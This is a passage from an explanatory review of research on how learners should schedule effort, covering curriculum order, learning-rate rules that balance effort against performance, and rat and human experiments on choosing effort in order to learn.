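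When the network learned both tasks from scratch, the best schedule was only slightly better than mixing them at random. Mori and colleagues did not model differences in difficulty between tasks, so this result does not contradict the easy-to-hard order. But it suggests that order matters much less when neither task is easier or better learned at the start.

Their schedule also leads to a rule that needs no advance plan, only an estimate of the learner's current error on each task. The learner trains on the new task until the two errors are similar, then alternates between the tasks. They tried the rule on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, with 10,000 examples of the old task and between 500 and 8,000 of the new one. With little new data, training on the new task alone worked best, and with more, mixing the tasks from the start worked about as well. The rule did well across this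 range because it shifts from one approach to the other as the errors change.

Mori and Mignacco studied how to order examples by difficulty in *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*. In their model, half of each input determines the correct answer and the other half is irrelevant. The irrelevant half is blank in easy examples and noisy in hard ones, and the network sees equal numbers of both. At a constant learning rate with no weight decay, the best order was easy, then hard, then easy again. Starting with hard examples helped the network learn the relevant signal, while starting with easy ones kept the weights on the irrelevant half small. The three-part schedule balanced these benefits. With strong weight decay, which keeps those weights small anyway, going from hard to easy was best.

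The three-part schedule also worked in a more realistic network. Mori and Mignacco trained a convolutional network, a standard design for images, on photographs placed beside either a black square or random noise. Averaged over 30 runs per schedule, the best result came from using the first 35% of the training set as easy examples, the next 50% as hard ones, and the last 15% as easy ones again. This schedule beat both easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy training.

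Easy-to-hard became the best order in every setting tested once the learning rate could also vary. The best learning rate then fell sharply when the hard examples began. This setup is closer to the engagement experiments, where a coefficient sets both the emphasis on a task and the speed of learning from it. But the comparison is loose, because easy and hard examples in this model belong to the same task, whereas Carrasco-Davis and colleagues compared different tasks and categories.

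Together with the example of the one-hour and three-hour tasks, these results suggest that the easy-to-hard order depends partly on counting performance throughout training rather than only at the end. Mori and Mignacco point out that their method could minimize the average error over training instead of the final error. Running it with each objective on the same model would show how much the objective alone changes the order.

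## How fast to learn, and the comparison with mental effort in animals

The learning rate is a natural quantity for a learner to control because it directly sets the speed of learning. To find the best rate at each moment, Carrasco-Davis and colleagues extended bilevel programming, which formalizes the inner and outer loops described earlier. Franceschi and colleagues (2018) had used it to treat meta-learning and the tuning of settings as one problem, usually with only a few inner steps. The extension counts performance over all of training and adds a discount factor and a control cost.

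The learner was a two-layer linear network trained on the hierarchical dataset. Its control signal ρ(t) multiplied the ordinary learning rate by 1 + ρ(t). The paper compares two penalties on control, βρ², which penalizes only departures from the ordinary rate, and β(1 + ρ)², which penalizes all learning. The best rate rose when the learner gave more weight to later rewards or when the penalty was smaller, and it changed in steps as the network learned each level of the hierarchy.

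When all learning carried a penalty and β was high, the best plan left the deeper levels of the hierarchy, which hold the finer distinctions, unlearned. In the seven-feature version of the dataset, learning the individual items removes only the last 2 of the 12 units of squared error. It also takes the longest, and the learner incurs the penalty for control all that time, so leaving them unlearned can be the best use of effort.

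### A rule for the learning rate

The 2023 method finds such schedules by running through the whole of training again and again. In January 2026, Valentina Njaradi, Rodrigo Carrasco-Davis, Peter Latham and Andrew Saxe replaced the search with a formula in *Optimal Learning Rate Schedule for Balancing Effort and Performance*. If the cost of learning at rate μ is βμ² and there is no discounting, the best rate is

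μ*(t) = √((P(T) − P(t)) / β),

where P(t) is current performance and P(T) is the performance that the learner will reach at the end if it follows the best schedule.

The rule follows from a quantity that stays constant during the best run, P(t) + βμ(t)². A simple argument shows why. In gradient flow, a single learning rate cannot change the path that the weights take, only the speed at which they travel along it. Crossing a short stretch of the path, of length ds, takes a time of ds/μ. Time spent there costs effort at a rate of βμ². It also costs P(T) − P(t) in lost performance, because any time saved would become extra time at the end, when the learner performs at P(T) and has stopped paying to learn. The stretch therefore costs

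[(P(T) − P(t))/μ + βμ] ds.

Learning faster lowers the first term and raises the second, and their sum is smallest when the two terms are equal. Setting them equal gives βμ(t)² = P(T) − P(t), so P(t) + βμ(t)² equals P(T) throughout learning. Dividing by β and taking the square root gives the rule.

Njaradi and colleagues derive the same result with a more general method, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, which gives the condition for optimal control in continuous time. Their derivation also covers other convex cost functions, though some require a numerical solution.

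For a linear perceptron, a network with one layer of weights, the rule yields the whole schedule in advance. Let σ be the spread of the inputs and d the distance from the starting weights to the correct ones. With σ = 1, d² = 2 and T = 1, the loss starts at 1 and the best rate is

μ(t) = θ tan(θ(1 − t)), where θ = cos(θ)/√β.

These figures are calculated from the paper's equations but do not appear in it:

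| | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate at the start | 0.67 | 1.71 |
| Learning rate halfway | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Loss at the end | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Total loss and effort, best schedule | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Total loss and effort, best constant rate | 0.84 | 0.66 |

A learner that made no effort would have a total of 1. So the best constant rate achieves about four fifths of the possible benefit in both cases, and good timing adds the rest.

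The rule also implies that during a plateau the learner should hold its learning rate steady instead of trying harder, because P(T) − P(t) does not change while performance is flat. In a small network with tanh units, the rule matched the schedule found by numerical optimization. On MNIST, where the network learned from random batches, the schedule was noisy but still beat the best constant rate.

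### Estimating where learning will end

The earlier objection to the learning effort framework was that a learner would need to know the task's statistics before it began. With the rule, the learner needs only one number in advance, P(T), which it can revise as it goes. In the tests above, however, the authors supplied that number, either from a numerically optimized run or, for MNIST, by searching for the value that earned the most reward.

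They then tested whether a learner could estimate P(T) from memory. The learner stores the performance curve of every task it completes. On a new task, it compares the curve so far with the stored ones, giving recent points more weight, and averages the stored curves' final performances, giving similar curves more weight. Over 1,000 episodes, each with a new randomly generated task, the estimates became more accurate as memories accumulated and as the learner saw more of the current curve. Erratic curves remained harder to predict. All the tasks came from one family, so the stored curves were a better guide than they would be for an unfamiliar kind of task.

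In a separate test on a single neuron, the rule still beat the best constant rate when the estimate of P(T) was wrong by up to 20%, but larger errors could make it worse than a constant rate.

A prediction that learning will end at a high loss can make itself come true. Suppose the perceptron with β = 1 predicts that its loss will fall only to 0.8, when the best schedule would reach 0.55. Under the rule, it starts at a rate of 0.45, reaches a loss of 0.8 about halfway through and stops learning. The prediction was correct, and another curve ending at 0.8 is stored in memory. Past final losses are therefore a good basis for setting the rate only if the past learning went well.

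The 1,000-episode test offered some protection against this trap. Its learner had a penalty-free base learning rate of 10, so it kept improving and storing better learning curves even when it expected little improvement. With the paper's settings, an expected improvement of 1 would add only about 4 to that base rate. Njaradi and colleagues report qualitatively similar results without penalty-free learning, but the main test is stronger evidence that memory can predict final performance than that the rule can drive learning on its own.

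They connect P(T) with self-efficacy, a person's belief in their ability to succeed at a task. People with more self-efficacy tend to invest more effort and persist longer, as the rule would predict. They also suggest that overestimating one's current level could explain why some good students struggle after moving to a harder school. They present these parallels as qualitative, and a link between confidence and effort would fit many other theories too.

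### What the rule leaves out

The rule sets one learning rate for the whole network on one task. It can't divide effort among tasks, so it can't reproduce the easy-to-hard order seen in the engagement experiments. The derivation requires smooth networks, which excludes those with the widely used ReLU units, because their response has a sharp corner. The rule also sets no upper limit on effort. When there is a lot to gain from a task, it sets a very high learning rate at the start, whereas a person might give up.

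The form of the cost is another assumption. Njaradi and colleagues cite evidence that learning can have a cost, including studies in which intensive learning shortened insects' lives or reduced their reproduction, but nobody has measured how that cost grows with the speed of learning.

The exact rule also fails once the learner discounts later rewards. For a single neuron with weight w, Njaradi and colleagues derive an approximation instead:

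μ*(t) ≈ (dP/dw)² / (2β [1/(T − t) − ½ log γ]).

A smaller γ makes the bracket larger and the rate lower. The squared slope in the numerator measures how much a small change in the weight would improve performance. For a single neuron this slope is steepest at the start, so discounting reduces effort, but most of it still comes early.

A two-layer network with small starting weights behaves differently because its loss gradient is almost zero at the start. Njaradi and colleagues optimized its learning rate numerically over 80 units of time, with γ between 0.1 and 1. They call the network linear in the main text but list tanh units in the methods. Under strong discounting, the best rate stayed near zero at first, then rose gradually and later fell. Early effort would mostly have been made on a plateau, where learning is slow, and the reward beyond it was too distant to count for much. At γ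 = 0.1, reward loses nine tenths of its weight with each unit of time. Whether early effort is worthwhile therefore depends on how strongly the learner discounts future reward, as well as on the task.

### From the value of control to the value of learning

The link between this mathematics and mental effort goes through EVC, the theory that the brain weighs the expected payoff of control against its cost. In EVC, the value of using control a in state s has a recursive form,

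EVC(s, a) = E[r + γ EVC(s′, a′)] − C(a),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the control used there. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues turn this into their value formula in a few steps. They let the state be the time t, fix one control g(t) for each time, and assume that t always leads to t + δt. They then write reward and cost as rates, substitute the equation into itself until time T, and let δt shrink to zero. The sum becomes the integral of discounted performance minus cost.

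These assumptions remove much of what makes EVC a theory of decisions. An agent in EVC can face several possible outcomes and choose its next control after seeing which one occurred. In the simplified version there is only one outcome, and the learner follows a plan fixed in advance. The network's weights at time t depend on all the control used before then, so time can represent the state only because the plan is fixed. The 2026 rule restores some of the missing feedback because it responds to current performance.

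The framework adds an account of how control affects learning. EVC always allowed for future rewards, but computer models of it had counted only immediate ones. *The Value of Learning and Cognitive Control Allocation* (Masís, Musslick and Cohen, 2021) included future rewards in a simulation. On each of six trials, an agent chose between a learnable task, at which it could improve, and a fixed task, at which it couldn't. It compared all 64 possible sequences of choices. An agent that ignored future rewards always chose the fixed task, while one with γ = 0.9 always chose the learnable task, which at first required more control and gave less reward but later gave more reward for less control.

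This is one possible explanation for why people sometimes choose the harder of two tasks for the same reward. Other researchers had proposed that effort is valuable in itself, but in this model it is worthwhile only because of what the agent expects to earn later. A testable prediction of the model is that a learnable task should be more attractive when people expect to continue for longer or improve faster. However, the model assumes that each trial of practice adds a fixed amount of skill, so control affects how well the agent performs but not how much it learns from a trial. The effect of control on learning is central to the learning effort framework.

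### Slow answers in rats

Rats provide the most direct evidence that animals give up reward to learn. In *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making*, Masís, Chapman and colleagues (2023) trained 26 rats to tell two objects apart on a screen. A rat answered by licking a port on the left or right, and received water if correct or a timeout if wrong. It could choose how long to look before answering, up to a few seconds.

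A rat that cannot yet tell the objects apart is right about half the time however long it looks, so it would get the most water per minute by guessing quickly. Instead, the rats answered slowly at first and sped up as they improved. One representative rat gave up more than 20% of its possible reward rate at the start, and the average over all 26 showed the same trend. By the end of training, about 15 of them were getting over 99% of the maximum rate estimated for their ability.

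The team explained this with a model in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold and triggers an answer. With a higher threshold, the rat looks longer and has more evidence when it finds out whether it was right, so it learns more from each trial.

To test whether slower answers cause faster learning, the team gave 12 trained rats a new pair of objects. Seven rats, chosen at random, had to answer more slowly than their own previous average, and the other five had to answer faster. The slow group's accuracy rose more steeply. Its reward rate was lower at first but overtook the fast group's halfway through the experiment, and its total reward tended to be higher by the end. The groups were small, but random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison of naturally slow and fast rats. The team left out one rat in the fast group because it failed to learn,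 which if anything made the difference look smaller.

Another experiment tested whether rats slow down only when there is something to learn. Sixteen trained rats saw new visible objects, and eight saw objects too transparent to tell apart. The first group slowed down for many sessions. The second group slowed down only in the first half of the first session, then answered faster than before the experiment. A general habit of slowing down after mistakes cannot explain this, because the second group was still wrong half the time as it sped up.

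### How closely the rats match the model

Njaradi and colleagues compared their theory with one part of this study, which contrasted the four rats that slowed down most on the new visible objects with the four that slowed down least. The rats that slowed down most began with a lower reward rate than the others and ended with a higher one. Two simulated neurons produced similarly shaped curves. One followed the optimal learning rate, and the other used the same schedule at 0.6 times the strength.

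The resemblance is only qualitative. The simulation controls a learning rate, whereas the rats controlled how long they looked. The simulated curves show performance minus effort, while the rats' curves show water earned per unit of time. Njaradi and colleagues argue that the two are comparable because a rat that looks longer has time for fewer trials, but they could not determine either group's cost of effort or discount factor. Two curves would also cross under almost any theory in which an early sacrifice speeds up learning. Masís and Saxe worked on both the rat study and the 2023 framework, so the agreement does not come from independent groups.

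A simpler strategy could produce the same behaviour. In simulations by Masís and colleagues, an agent started any new task with a fairly high threshold, then lowered it towards the best value for immediate reward. It earned 99% of the highest possible total. This strategy requires no calculation of future rewards, and it matched the rats better than the optimal plan, which started with much slower answers. Rats might therefore have a useful habit of examining new things carefully until they prove uninformative. The researchers mention curiosity as a possible source of this habit.

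Mendonça, Drugowitsch and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of learning on perceptual decisions*, best explained rats' speed and accuracy in judging odours by combining the build-up of evidence with learning from recent rewards. Some changes in response time could therefore come from this trial-by-trial learning, without any long-term plan.

### Expectations in people

In *Learning expectations shape initial cognitive control allocation* (2024), Masís, Musslick and Cohen tested whether people's expectations about their own learning affect their effort. They combined the rat model with their earlier account of the value of learning. The combined model predicts that people should deliberate longer on a new task if they start with more skill or expect to learn faster, and that expected learning should matter less for those who are already skilled. An agent interested only in immediate reward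 would consider its current skill but not its learning rate.

The researchers recruited 197 people online and analysed data from 159. Participants first completed 200 trials in which they judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, with only 5%, 10% or 15% of the dots moving together. In the next block, without their knowledge, the dots moved entirely at random. Because there was no overall direction to detect, response times in the first 25 trials of this block should mainly reflect how much evidence people were waiting for.

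Masís and colleagues found that people who had started with more skill or learned faster in the first block took longer to decide in the second. Expected learning also seemed to matter less for skilled people, but in the decision times this was only a trend (p = 0.1). The analysis controlled for each person's caution at the end of the first block. But the researchers measured learning rates rather than assigning them, so a trait such as conscientiousness could have caused both the faster learning and the longer deliberation. It is also unclear whether people used expectations deliberately, since in pilot studies they were not reliably aware that they had improved. A later version of the work, *Learning expectations shape cognitive control allocation*, appeared in *PNAS* in November 2025 and reaches the same main conclusion.

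### Possible roles for brain chemicals

Both papers on optimal learning suggest that neuromodulators could signal some of the quantities in their equations. The 2023 paper's suggestions draw on Kenji Doya's 2002 theory, which gives each neuromodulator a role in reinforcement learning.

| Chemical | Carrasco-Davis and colleagues | Njaradi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Errors in predicted reward, perhaps task engagement | Gaps between expected and observed performance |
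| Serotonin | The discount factor, γ | The estimate of P(T), and the cost of effort, β |
| Noradrenaline | Randomness in choosing actions, perhaps gain | The cost of effort and the mobilization of control |
| Acetylcholine | The learning rate | No role proposed |

These are hypotheses, and neither paper tests them against neural recordings. They also differ between the papers. Serotonin, for example, represents patience in the 2023 paper but mainly expected performance and the cost of effort in the 2026 paper. These quantities have similar effects on behaviour. A drug that made an animal work harder at learning could have made it more patient, more confident or less sensitive to effort, and measuring the learning rate alone would not distinguish these explanations. An experiment would have to vary the length of the task, the animal's expectations and the cost of effort independently to separate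 them.
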